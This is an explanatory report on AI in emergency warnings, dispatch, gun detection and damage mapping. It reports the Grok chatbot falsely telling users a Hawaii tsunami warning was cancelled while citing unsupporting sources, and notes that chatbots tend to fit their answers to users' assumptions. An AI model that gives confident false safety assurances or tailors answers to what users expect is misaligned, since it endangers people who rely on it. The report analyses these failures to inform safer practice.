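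How people respond to a warning may also depend on who sent it. In two online experiments with 599 residents of China, *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* found that people trusted government warnings more than AI warnings, and trusted government warnings even more when the two agreed. This is a reason for an agency to issue an AI-drafted alert as its own message, provided that it has checked the alert well enough to take responsibility for it.

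Some officials are already using chatbots without permission. Bittle (2026) reports in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* that most emergency agencies do not allow staff to use generative AI, which produces text and images, but that most experts think its use is probably already widespread in state and local agencies. This is an informed guess, since staff have good reason not to mention it. A ban that staff ignore may be worse than a rule that allows limited use, because nobody checks a message for AI errors if AI was officially not used to write it.

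### A hurricane graphic and a map of invented towns

In October 2026, a county emergency manager published an incorrect, chatbot-made graphic showing where Hurricane Isaias might bring a "sting jet" of high winds to the Alabama coast. Meteorologists normally use "sting jet" for a narrow stream of very strong wind that descends in some storms outside the tropics, so the term alone was reason to question the graphic.

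Bittle heard about the graphic from Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama and had learned of it from a meteorologist. The manager wanted people to focus on the risk to the county and asked AI for help. "It did what he wanted it to do," Myers said, "but it was not meteorologically accurate." The manager's request was based on the assumption that the county was in danger, and chatbots tend to produce answers that fit such assumptions. He then published the result, apparently without having a meteorologist check it. It is unclear whether anyone acted on the graphic. An exaggerated wind map could lead people to evacuate unnecessarily, or distract them from a worse hazard such as flooding from the sea.

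The US National Weather Service (NWS), which issues the country's official weather warnings, made a similar mistake in January 2026. Its office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie in Idaho on a map that showed two nonexistent towns. The map gave "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and placed "Whata Bod", just to the south, outside the area of stronger gusts. Mellen (2026), in *‘Whata Bod’*, reports that the office had used generative AI to create the base map, the background for the forecast.

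Image generators make this kind of error because they draw labels the way they draw coastlines, by producing shapes that resemble those in their training pictures. Unless someone connects the generator to a list of real places, nothing checks that a town exists or is in the right spot. Newer generators spell much better, which removes the most obvious clue. A map with "Grangeville" printed forty kilometres from the real town would be harder to catch than one with "Whata Bod".

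Several people could have prevented the error. Someone chose an image generator for a job that ordinary mapping software does reliably, and nobody checked the names against a real map before posting the image. NWS policy is to label experimental products, according to a former employee who worked there for 45 years, but this map had no label. The agency did not prohibit AI in public material. It had also lost hundreds of employees in the previous year, though Mellen does not establish that short staffing caused this mistake. The office deleted the post about Saturday's winds on Monday, the day *The Washington Post* asked about it, although the NWS said that it corrected the map quickly.

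The forecast was for fairly mild weather, so the map probably did no harm beyond embarrassing the agency. The same fault could be dangerous on a tornado map, because people who cannot find their town may think the warning does not cover them.

### The tsunami warning that Grok declared over

On 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast led to tsunami warnings around the ocean. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* reports that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center issued its warning for Hawaii at 2.43 p.m. Grok, the chatbot built into X, posted that the centre had cancelled it at 3.23 p.m. because data showed no significant waves. The post included the words "Hawaii is safe." The waves had not yet arrived, and the warning stayed in force until after 10.30 p.m., when the centre downgraded it to an advisory.

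Grok repeated the false claim to several users and cited sources that did not support it. Yet four minutes after the 3.23 p.m. claim, it gave another user the correct information that evacuations were under way. People also complained of false safety information in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that often appear above ordinary search results. At least one of them had triggered the summary by adding "+ai" to a search. Google replied that its search results update quickly and that it was now showing a dedicated tsunami alert.

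A chatbot's training ends months before a live event, so its answer has to rely on the pages and posts it retrieves at that moment. In the first hour of an emergency, some of those are out of date, refer to another coast or repeat a rumour. Nobody has published an explanation of Grok's error. Reports of earlier tsunami warnings, many of which were cancelled without serious waves, may have made a cancellation seem likely here too. The claim included an exact time and a reason, which made it sound like an official bulletin, and its wording expressed no doubt.

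Grok's error could affect someone's safety only through a series of human choices. The company behind Grok let it reply publicly about a live emergency, and users asked it instead of opening the warning centre's page. They then had to decide whether to keep driving uphill. There is no evidence that anyone turned back. Because the tsunami did no major damage, people who believed Grok would probably have been safe anyway, but larger waves might have put them in danger.

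People who saw both Grok's post and the official warning may have been fairly well protected. In the Chinese experiments, participants who received conflicting warnings tended to follow the more serious one, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. This finding doesn't apply to people who saw only Grok's post, since they had no second warning to compare it with.

### A 2026 test with real alerts

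Chatbots have improved since 2025, but their answers about live danger still depend on whether they have the current alerts. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) describes an incident during a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona, when an AI assistant without access to official alerts said that none were active, although the National Weather Service had issued two.

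To measure how often this happens, Fadurudeen recorded real NWS alerts over four days in October 2026 and replayed them to Claude Sonnet 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic. The test included 69 cases with an active alert and 32 without one. Some versions of the assistant received the alerts' headlines, and others received only the location, season and current weather. Fadurudeen read every answer to the alert cases and counted it as false reassurance if it denied the alert or the hazard.

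| What the model received | False reassurance during an alert | Any alarm on a quiet day | Moderate or stronger alarm on a quiet day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 26 of 69 | 31 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| No alerts, and an instruction to admit this | 31 of 69 | 32 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| Alerts, with basic instructions | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| Alerts, with the assistant's full instructions | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

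Supplying the alerts eliminated false reassurance in this test. Instructing the model to state that it had no access to them did not help. Only 12 of the 69 answers included that statement, and 31 still described calm conditions or no immediate threat, compared with 26 under the basic instructions. That difference could be due to chance. Without the alerts, even answers that gave no false reassurance were often useless. Under the basic instructions, 19 of the 69 were about the wrong hazard.

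Data alone is not enough to prevent false alarms on quiet days. Given the alerts but only basic instructions, the model raised at least a minor alarm in 28 of 32 cases where there was nothing to report. Adding one sentence, which told it to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency, cut this to 10. The full instructions cut it to none. Removing that sentence from them made almost no difference, so other parts of the full instructions also helped prevent false alarms.

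Two failures had little to do with the model's judgement. An early version of the test included ten "tsunami warnings" that were actually NWS test messages, because the software did not check whether an alert was real. Three requests during real alerts returned no advice, probably because the answers hit a length limit, so the bottom row has 66 cases instead of 69.

The study is small, and Fadurudeen both built the assistant and graded its answers. The grading rules also changed after a first pass, which lowered the full assistant's false reassurance rate from 9.1% to zero. The recording computer was asleep for 77% of the four days, so the test probably missed many short-lived warnings, and it included almost no tornadoes or hurricanes. Even without these problems, zero failures in 69 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%. The large difference between the results with and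 without the alerts is more convincing than the exact zeros.

An agency can apply these findings to its own chatbot, which should fetch current alerts before every answer, ignore any marked as tests, and give different replies for "there is no alert" and "we could not check". If the connection fails, the chatbot should give the official page and phone number without describing conditions. Giving the chatbot a narrow job also helps. Inside Climate News' *AI Can Help Limit the Spread of Misinformation During Natural Disaster* describes Clara, a Red Cross chatbot that told people about shelters and financial help during Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. The Red Cross could supply and update that information itself.

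### Translating warnings

AI may help most with translation, since the alternative is often no translation. Canada's Météo computer system began translating weather forecasts between English and French in 1977, handling about 80% of the material and sending the rest to people. In the United States, the NWS worked with an AI company, Lilt, and Spanish-speaking NWS forecasters cut the time needed to translate a hurricane bulletin from an hour to less than ten minutes. If a flood is three hours away, saving more than 50 minutes preserves over a quarter of the time people have to get out.

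Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym (2026), in *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*, tested whether people would do the right thing after reading AI-translated emergency instructions. In late 2024 they had ChatGPT translate an Australian state government's earthquake instructions into Chinese and Spanish. They then asked native speakers studying in Melbourne and Tarragona what each translated instruction meant.

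"Drop to the ground" was translated into a Chinese phrase that can mean lying face down, and about half the answers included that position, which the researchers considered dangerous. The instruction not to use a doorway was meant to stop people sheltering under a weak door frame. Only 44% of the Spanish speakers understood this, while others thought it meant not opening a door or not walking through one. Among those who read the Chinese version, 66% understood it.

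These figures overstate the faults of the whole translation, because the researchers had shortened the text by half to concentrate the doubtful passages. They also did not test a human translation, which might have had trouble with the same slogan. The state's website had no official translation of these instructions, so a Spanish speaker in Melbourne would otherwise have had to rely on the English.

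The researchers next asked ChatGPT to list the features of good warnings in each language and revise its translations to match. This corrected the Spanish translation of "door frame" but not the Chinese translation of "drop". By April 2025 ChatGPT was translating "door frame" correctly without the extra step, but it still got "drop" wrong. Part of the problem was the English phrase "drop, cover and hold on", which is easy to remember but does not say what to hold. Rewriting the English would improve the translations into every language.

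Fluent wording can make errors harder to notice. ChatGPT's revised Chinese sentence about the doorway was still ambiguous, but 44% of the Chinese speakers thought it was better than their own revision. Ayvazyan and colleagues suspect that its natural style hid the imprecision. These readers were training to be translators and could see the English original, whereas a resident receiving an alert would have only the translation.

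Chinese and Spanish are also among the easier languages for AI, because there is so much text to learn from. *CrisiLangs* (Gonella, Menini and Guerini, 2026) cites a test of crisis translation in 30 languages that found substantially worse results for languages with little digital text and for translation out of English. An English-speaking flood service therefore has to translate in the harder direction. Its least reliable translations may go to its smallest language communities, whose languages its staff on duty are also least likely to speak.

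Gonella and colleagues tried having AI write the warning directly in the reader's language instead. They had native speakers translate the English warnings for 1,000 events into Italian, German, Greek and Bulgarian, then trained a small model on about 800 of the events and tested it on 100 others. In every language, the trained model's messages were closer to the reference warnings than the untrained model's. One native speaker per language then compared messages the model had produced with different amounts of randomness, and most often preferred those produced with little. Varied phrasing doesn't improve a warning, so an agency should keep the randomness low. The study did not test whether readers would act correctly on the messages, and it used only one judge per language.

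An agency can avoid much of this risk by translating templates before the flood season and leaving blanks for the place, time and route, so that during a flood the officer only has to fill in a few names and numbers. Twelve templates in six languages make 72 translations. If each takes an hour to write and check, one person could finish them in about two weeks, or less if AI writes the first drafts.

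### Fake disaster videos

During the July 2025 tsunami warnings, videos of enormous waves spread online. Full Fact's *Footage showing tsunami engulfing Russian towns is AI-generated* (2025) examined a compilation of ten clips with more than 12,000 likes. Four of the clips had circulated before the earthquake in a video presented as footage of floods in Texas, and the other six were probably AI-generated too. Russia reported no deaths from the real event.

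Such videos can mislead officials as well as residents. A dispatcher may believe one and send a crew to a dry street, or may have seen so many that they dismiss a genuine plea for help. In *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, Beaty (2025) points out that interest in a viral post can halve in under two hours, so a correction often comes after most people have seen the post. Before acting on a video, an officer can search for earlier copies, look for a landmark, and phone someone nearby. These checks also work on old footage with a new caption, which caused the same trouble long before AI.

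### How to draft a warning with AI

A safe procedure starts with the duty officer entering the facts in fixed fields, before AI writes anything. Many alert systems already use the Common Alerting Protocol, a standard format with fields for most of these facts. The table shows how the river town might fill in the fields.

| Field | Entry | What AI may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Real alert, not a test | Nothing |
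| Sender | Town Flood Service | Nothing |
| Hazard and effect | River likely to overtop the embankment; water up to a metre deep | Put it in plain words and translate it |
| Place | Mill Street and Station Road | Nothing |
| Time | From 2 a.m. on Tuesday 8 December | Nothing, apart from the date format |
| What to do | Leave now by North Road. Do not use Low Lane. | Translate it, if there is no approved translation |
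| Expiry | 10 a.m. on Tuesday 8 December | Nothing |

The message might then read: "Town Flood Service: The river is likely to flood Mill Street and Station Road from 2 a.m. on Tuesday 8 December. Water could be a metre deep. Leave now by North Road. Do not use Low Lane. Stay away until we send an all-clear." This has all five of Sutton's elements and fits within 360 characters.

Instructions to the public should use wording that specialists have already approved. *The Warning Lexicon* (Sutton, Olson and Waugh, 2024) offers 112 such statements covering 48 hazards. Ordinary software can paste the chosen statement into the message after the AI has finished writing, so that the model cannot drop the "not" from "Do not use Low Lane". It can also compare every name, number and time in the draft with the fields and block the message if any differ. Maps should come from mapping software, and AI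 should not write or change their labels.

A named person then approves the message after checking it against the fields, not just reading it for sense. Each translation needs approval from someone who reads the language, unless it uses a template that such a person has already approved. Approvers miss errors too, so their approval should not be the only safeguard, but it makes someone answerable. In Ayvazyan and colleagues' study, one of the Spanish students had in mind the late and vague warnings before the 2024 floods in Valencia, and objected that if ChatGPT did the work alone, "nobody is really at fault besides whoever wrote the prompt".

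The expiry time marks when phones, websites and chatbots should stop presenting the alert as current. It should include the date, because a screenshot showing only "until 10 a.m." will still look current the next day. The danger may continue after the alert expires, so the officer needs to extend the warning or send an all-clear before then. In an online experiment with 815 residents of Portland, Oregon, *Are we safe yet* found that a follow-up message made the alerts easier to understand and the sender more credible. Follow-ups about how the emergency had ended and what to do next worked better on many measures than those that gave only the alert's status.

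If the warning contains an error, the agency sends a correction through every channel and in every language it used for the original. The officer should also have a correction template ready, with gaps for what was wrong, what is true and what people should do now. "Please disregard the previous message" is a poor correction because someone already driving down Low Lane needs to know whether to turn round. The agency also updates its web page immediately, because chatbots may still be drawing their answers from it.

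## Using AI on emergency calls, alarms and dispatch

When a town receives a flood warning, its emergency lines get busy. Some callers are trapped, some want to know whether a road is open, and one may be having an unrelated heart attack. Dispatchers answer these calls, find out what is wrong and where, and decide which crew to send, though many centres split this work between two people. AI can now help with most of these tasks.

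| Task | What the AI does | Example of a serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Answering non-urgent calls | Asks what the caller wants, then answers, takes a report or transfers the call | Records a gas leak as a complaint about a smell |
| Transcribing and translating | Turns speech into text in the dispatcher's language | Writes "fifty Mill Street" for "fifteen" |
| Flagging likely cardiac arrests | Looks for patterns of words that were typical of past arrests | Raises no alert during a real arrest |
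| Ranking incidents | Scores calls by urgency and groups those that seem to be about the same event | Merges two fires in one street |
| Turning camera or sensor readings into alarms | Looks for a gun, smoke or gas | Raises an alarm over a harmless object |

Reading the address back to the caller catches many transcription errors, as it did before AI. Translation is harder to check because the dispatcher may not understand the caller's language. But AI can start translating at once, while a caller may have to wait for an interpreter.

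AI can also cause problems for a dispatch centre that doesn't use it. Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents* describes CrimeRadar, an app that summarises public dispatch audio and sends alerts to people's phones. The app reported an apartment fire in Longmont, but the linked audio gave no location and the city had received no report of such a fire. One fire district plans to move to a non-public channel, which should keep its audio out of the app but will also shut out reporters and residents who listen for good reasons.

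AI can also prompt false emergency calls. The OECD's *AI-Generated 'Homeless Man' Prank on TikTok Triggers Emergency Calls and Police Warnings* (2025) describes pranksters in the United States and Britain who used AI-generated pictures to fake home invasions. Dispatchers would struggle to recognise such a call as false, because the frightened caller believes the invasion is real.

### Which calls AI may handle alone

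It is safer for a centre to decide which calls AI handles by what would happen if the AI got the call wrong than to give it every call to the non-emergency number. Callers often misjudge how serious their problem is. For example, someone may ring that number about an alarm that keeps beeping and mention in passing that the whole family has a headache, which could be carbon monoxide poisoning. AI is suitable for a question about a shelter's opening hours or a report of a pothole. A call about an injury, a fire, a smell of gas or a missing child should go to a person.

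Suppose a non-emergency line takes 100,000 calls a year, and 500 of them conceal an emergency. An AI system that transfers 98% of those 500 will miss ten emergencies. Dispatchers who recognise 96% will miss twenty, and other callers may hang up before a dispatcher answers. The AI would be the better choice on these invented figures, but a centre can only find out which is better for its own callers by measuring both. To measure the AI, people need to listen to a random sample of the calls it handled alone, since those include the emergencies it missed.

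Callers also need an easy way to reach a person. The system should say at the start that it is AI and transfer anyone who asks for a person, however they phrase it. It should also transfer callers who go silent or whom it has failed to understand twice. The call should stay connected during the transfer, because some callers may not manage to hang up and redial. The dispatcher should get the transcript but ask for the address again.

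### The Copenhagen trial

In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood, and the patient's chance of survival falls with every minute without chest compressions (CPR). A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can tell the caller how to start compressions. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether AI could help Copenhagen's dispatchers, who are nurses and paramedics, recognise cardiac arrests more often.

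The software analyzed emergency calls and estimated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. If the estimate passed a threshold, the software could show a prominent alert on the dispatcher's screen. Between September 2018 and December 2019, it flagged 5,847 of the 169,049 calls it processed. The researchers randomly assigned 5,242 of the flagged calls to two groups, and dispatchers saw the alerts for only one group. Most of the alerts were false. After excluding those and some other calls, such as repeat calls about the same patient, the researchers compared 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

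| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time until the dispatcher recognised it | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Average time until the software flagged it | 1.4 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

The alerts made no statistically significant difference to how often or how quickly dispatchers recognised cardiac arrests, or to CPR instructions. However, the software flagged 85.0% of the 1,110 confirmed arrests among all the calls it processed, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. If dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances on urgent calls, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised.

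### Why a good detector may not help a human service

The trial included only arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers who saw no alert recognised 90.5% of those. Perfect use of the alerts could therefore have added at most 9.5 percentage points, but the researchers had planned the trial around a difference of 10. A rough calculation from their figures gives a 95% confidence interval from 2 points worse to 7 points better. The trial is good evidence against a large benefit, but it does not rule out a small one, which could still matter to a few patients a year.

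Dispatchers also had reason to doubt the alerts. About 82% of the alerts they saw were false, mainly because cardiac arrests are rare among emergency calls. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software didn't explain its predictions, so a dispatcher could not tell whether an alert was based on "he isn't breathing" or on a remark about last year's heart attack. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have trained the dispatchers more and that the software needed to produce fewer false alerts. Each alert could also prompt the dispatcher to ask a question such as "Is he breathing normally?", which takes a few seconds and provides new evidence.

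The trial could not show whether the software caused errors of omission. The software missed 15% of arrests, and dispatchers used to its alerts might have been slower to suspect an arrest when no alert appeared. The researchers randomised only flagged calls, so they had no comparison for the others. They also noted that dispatchers may have learned from the alerts and become better at recognising arrests on other calls, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

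Byrsell and colleagues (2021) later ran similar software on recordings of Swedish emergency calls, and it again tended to recognise cardiac arrests sooner than the dispatchers had. But nobody on those calls saw an alert, so the study, like Copenhagen's own earlier tests, could not show how alerts would affect dispatchers' performance. In Copenhagen, the software recognised 84.1% of arrests in the earlier tests and 85.0% in live use, but the dispatchers' performance hardly changed. A centre that wants to know whether AI will improve its service has to test the dispatchers and the software together.

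### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

In Copenhagen, people did not act on many correct alerts, whereas at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, in October 2025, people acted on a false alert that their colleagues had already cancelled. The school incident was not a disaster, but an alarm from a smoke camera or a gas sensor could go wrong in the same way.

The county's schools use software from the company Omnilert that searches camera images for guns. Omnilert's staff check the detections and forward some to the school district. According to Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the district's safety staff then either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, in which case nobody needs to act.

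On the evening of 20 October, a 16-year-old student, Taki Allen, was waiting outside Kenwood High School with a bag of Doritos. The district gave this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Safety staff review the images and cancel the alert |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal, unaware of the cancellation, reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
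| 7:23 p.m. | Police arrive |

The officers drew their guns and handcuffed Allen. They had arrived 17 minutes after the safety staff correctly cancelled the alarm. The cancellation could have stopped them in the 11 minutes before the principal sent the report or in the six minutes between then and their arrival.

### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported on its investigation in November 2025. According to The Banner, a local news organisation, the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the picture. The inspector general found that someone doing this on a phone could miss the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed that message only after the police had searched the grounds.

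Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that investigators also found weaknesses in the procedures, which let cancelled alerts reach the police as if they were still active. Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police* describes this as a failure in how the school delegated authority, because the safety staff had the job of deciding but nothing prevented the principal from acting on the alert separately. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the district also loses control over the notifications once the police are involved.

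The district told investigators that principals had received in-person training before the system went live. It provided no attendance logs, so the inspector general could not verify this. The report also found there had been only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training. Bureau of AI writes that the principal was apparently never trained.

The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training school leaders and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators that month.

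The report also found that the software "did not show any bias", and that it had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes that race played a part. One reason given for the finding is that the software doesn't consider race, but a detector can make more errors with some groups of people than others without having race as an input. Comparing the rates of false alerts for different groups of students would be a better test, though it would not show whether the principal and the police would have treated white students the same way.

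### What the students allege

Allen and three friends sued in November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the school system and the county, according to *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026). No court has ruled on the students' claims, which are described below.

*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the students' account. They allege that at least six police cars arrived, and that officers forced all four boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. One officer allegedly thanked them for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem". They also allege that the software had given a 90% probability of a gun, that the principal had sent the police officer a screenshot of the original footage, and that no responding officer had reviewed the footage.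 *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips for gun* (Griffith, 2026) quotes their claim that the district had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". This claim goes further than the inspector general's findings, since the district did have a review procedure and its staff followed it that evening.

Omnilert maintains that the system worked as designed because it detected a possible threat and passed it to people for review. That fairly describes the first two minutes, but the text messages were also part of the system, and they made the cancellation easy to miss.

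Without the software, probably nobody would have called the police about four boys eating crisps. But people also make such calls without AI, and they also fail to pass on important details. In Cleveland in 2014, a caller told an emergency call-taker that a boy's gun was "probably fake". The officers were never told this, and one of them shot and killed Tamir Rice, a twelve-year-old with a replica gun. At Kenwood, the principal's message reportedly described the object as "maybe not" a gun.

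### How often gun detectors are right

Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the software's detections in the county. Of the alerts that reached the schools over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 detections would lead to 400 alerts and fewer than four calls to the police. The lawsuit describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives, but some were for replica guns or other objects that deserved a closer look.

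These figures do not include guns that the software missed. A student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville high school in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that the company's software was running but did not detect the gun before the attacker fired. Carder (2026) writes in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* that an AI detection system in one district identified six real firearms. Whether that is a good result depends on how many guns the system missed and how many false alarms it raised.

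TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that Hempfield Area High School switched off a different AI weapons detector, which the school was helping to train, because the system kept mistaking everyday items for guns. Baltimore County kept Omnilert. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1267* describes a later alert at Parkville High School, where police searched the building and found no weapon.

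### Who may cancel an alarm, and how dispatchers find out

A centre should name the people who may cancel an alarm and make their decision binding on everyone who received the alarm. A rule that forbade anyone to act after a cancellation would prevent another incident like the one at Kenwood, but it could leave a school undefended when a reviewer makes a mistake. A principal who sees a real gun must therefore still be able to call the police. The principal should make that call as a new report, saying what they saw themselves and that reviewers cancelled the earlier alarm. The dispatcher can then bring the reviewer into the call.

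Fewer people should receive unreviewed alarms. If each recipient has a 2% chance of missing a cancellation and acting on the alarm, the chance that at least one does so is 26% with fifteen recipients (1 − 0.98¹⁵) and 6% with three. Sending fewer alarms also helps people take them seriously. An investigation of the shooting that killed 21 people at a Texas school found that frequent notifications from an alert system had made staff less responsive to them (Bruggeman, 2022, *Uvalde school's alert system hampered by poor Wi-Fi and desensitized staff*).

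A cancellation should change the original alarm instead of arriving as a separate message, so that anyone who opens the link sees "CANCELLED" across the picture, with the time and the reviewer's name. A forwarded screenshot won't update, so every alarm also needs a number. The dispatcher should look up this number before sending a crew, or while the crew is on its way, to see whether the alarm is still active. The check takes seconds and need not delay the response to a real emergency. At Kenwood, the dispatcher would have had up to six minutes to turn the officers back.

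To confirm that every crew has received a cancellation, the dispatcher asks each one to repeat it over the radio and ticks off on a list each crew that does. If a crew has not replied within a minute, the dispatcher calls again. This is harder when several organisations are involved. The Center for Crime Science and Violence Prevention, which evaluated an alert system linking Illinois schools to emergency services, found that coordinating the call centres and police departments that can serve a single school district was complicated. The organisations involved need to agree in advance which of them keeps the list.

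### How a disaster changes the load

Suppose a centre with ten dispatchers normally takes 60 calls an hour, each lasting three minutes. That is enough work for three people. After an earthquake, it gets 600 calls an hour, but its ten dispatchers can answer only 200. The table shows how much AI might help if it could take 60% of the calls.

| Situation | Calls an hour for dispatchers | Dispatchers needed | Calls joining the queue each hour |
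|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | 60 | 3 | 0 |
| Earthquake, no AI | 600 | 30 | 400 |
| Earthquake, AI takes 360 calls | 240 | 12 | 40 |
| The same, but a fifth of the AI's callers ask for a person | 312 | 16 | 112 |

AI helps a great deal here, but the queue still grows, and a caller who asks the AI to speak to a person may wait a long time. The centre therefore needs to move the most urgent callers to the front, and AI can help with that too.

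Ranking calls is harder in a disaster because, if most callers are in serious danger, sorting calls into "urgent" and "not urgent" gives the dispatcher little help. Grouping calls about the same event saves time, but software may also merge calls about different events. If forty people report a burning warehouse and one reports a family in a flooded basement two doors away, merging that call with the others means nobody will look for the family. A neighbourhood may also produce no calls because its phone mast has fallen, so dispatchers should send someone to check unusually quiet areas.

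False alerts also do more harm in a disaster. Copenhagen might have been able to spare 1,519 extra ambulances over 16 months, but when every ambulance is busy, sending one on a false cardiac arrest alert takes it from another patient. The centre may want to set a higher threshold for sending an ambulance on an alert alone, but still use weaker alerts to prompt a question to the caller.

The computers can also fail under load. During the Copenhagen trial, the software failed to process a quarter of the calls because its servers were too small even for ordinary traffic.

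### Testing for a surge

A centre can test its system by replaying recorded calls from past storms at ten times the usual call rate, with added background noise and callers in several languages. Actors can play new callers, since a recording can't answer the AI's questions. The team hides emergencies among the routine calls and counts how many the AI fails to pass on. If it passes on all of 50 hidden emergencies, the true miss rate could still be as high as 6%. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%, the team needs about 300 hidden emergencies with no misses.

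The team should also record the longest wait to reach a person, how many callers hang up, and how often the software merges separate incidents. During the busiest part of the test, the team can cancel three alarms and then ask every crew which alarms are still active.

Finally, the team switches the AI off without warning when the queue is longest. Dispatchers should be able to see at once which callers the AI was talking to, call them back, and carry on with paper forms if necessary. A centre that reduced its night shift after introducing AI may no longer have enough people to do this.

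## Mapping damage and directing aid with AI

Emergency calls show relief agencies where people need help, but only where people can still phone. Agencies need pictures of everywhere else, and after a large disaster they often have too many. Teams flying small drones (sUAS) at recent American disasters collected between 47 and 369 gigabytes of pictures a day, more than the specialists on the scene could look through (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025, *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*). AI can grade the damage to buildings in such pictures within minutes, and SAPEA counts this among the tasks that suit AI. But agencies use the resulting damage maps to decide where to send search teams, tents and money, so a family whose ruined house appears intact on the map may get help late or not at all.

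### How a model grades a building

A typical model compares pictures from before and after the disaster. It finds the outline of each building or takes the outlines from an existing map. It then assigns a damage class to every pixel inside an outline and uses the totals to choose one class for the whole building. Some models don't use earlier pictures, such as the drone model that Manzini and colleagues describe, which uses pictures from after the storm laid over outlines from an existing map.

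The model learns the classes from pictures that people have labelled, so it can learn their mistakes too. Many researchers use the Joint Damage Scale, which has four grades of damage and a fifth class for outlines with no obvious building inside.

| Grade | What the person labelling looks for |
|---|---|
| No damage | No sign of flooding, burns, or damage to the structure or roof |
| Minor damage | Missing roof tiles, slight burns, or some water around the building |
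| Major damage | Part of a wall or roof collapsed or missing, or signs of flooding all round |
| Destroyed | Collapsed, completely under water, or gone |

The scale is hard to apply. In *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025), 83 people used it to label satellite pictures, and a committee then changed 24% of the labels in one round of review.

### Precision and recall

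Recall is the share of destroyed buildings that a model marks as destroyed. Precision is the share of buildings marked as destroyed that really are. Suppose a storm destroys 500 buildings, and a model has 70% recall and 60% precision. It correctly marks 350 of the 500 and misses 150. Those 350 are 60% of all the buildings it marks, so it marks about 583 in total, about 233 of them wrongly.

A supplier could truthfully call this map 96% accurate, because it is right about 9,617 of the 10,000 buildings, but a map that marked nothing as destroyed would be 95% accurate. The map's total of 583 destroyed buildings is not much help either. It is only 17% too high because the wrongly flagged buildings offset the missed ones.

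Researchers often combine precision and recall in an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here the F1 score is 2 × 0.6 × 0.7 / (0.6 + 0.7), or about 0.65. A perfect model would score 1.

An average recall of 70% can also hide differences between places. Suppose two districts each have 250 destroyed buildings, and the model finds 80% of them in the first and 60% in the second. The agency has 500 shelter kits, one for each family that lost its home. Its inspectors remove buildings flagged by mistake, and the agency then divides the kits between the districts in proportion to the destroyed buildings left on the map.

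| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed buildings | 250 | 250 |
| Found by the model | 200 | 150 |
| Missed | 50 | 100 |
| Shelter kits received | 286 | 214 |

The first district gets 36 kits too many and the second gets 36 too few. If the agency delivers only to addresses on the map, 100 families in the second district get nothing, twice as many as in the first. The inspectors' visits raise the map's precision but do not prevent this, because the 150 missed buildings are not on the list and nobody visits them.

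### Drones after two American hurricanes

Manzini, Perali and Murphy's model was the first of its kind used during federally declared disasters in the United States, Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. It graded damage to 415 buildings in Florida in about 18 minutes. On 4,092 buildings from four disasters outside its training data, its F1 score, averaged over the five classes, was 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. The team reviewed all the hurricane results before passing them on but did not check them against ground inspections, so their accuracy is unknown.

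Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning* that the model graded buildings quickly, but pictures took about a day to reach the computer that ran it, largely because wireless connections in the disaster area were poor. To save time, a field team sent lower-resolution pictures of one town, Dekle Beach, in which each pixel covered about 25 centimetres. The researchers judged the resulting labels invalid and withheld them. When they later ran the model on the full-resolution pictures, 83% of the buildings got a different label. The invalid labels would have been released if someone who understood the model had not checked them first. Building outlines also did not line up with the pictures, and moving them into place changed 39% of the labels in the same town.

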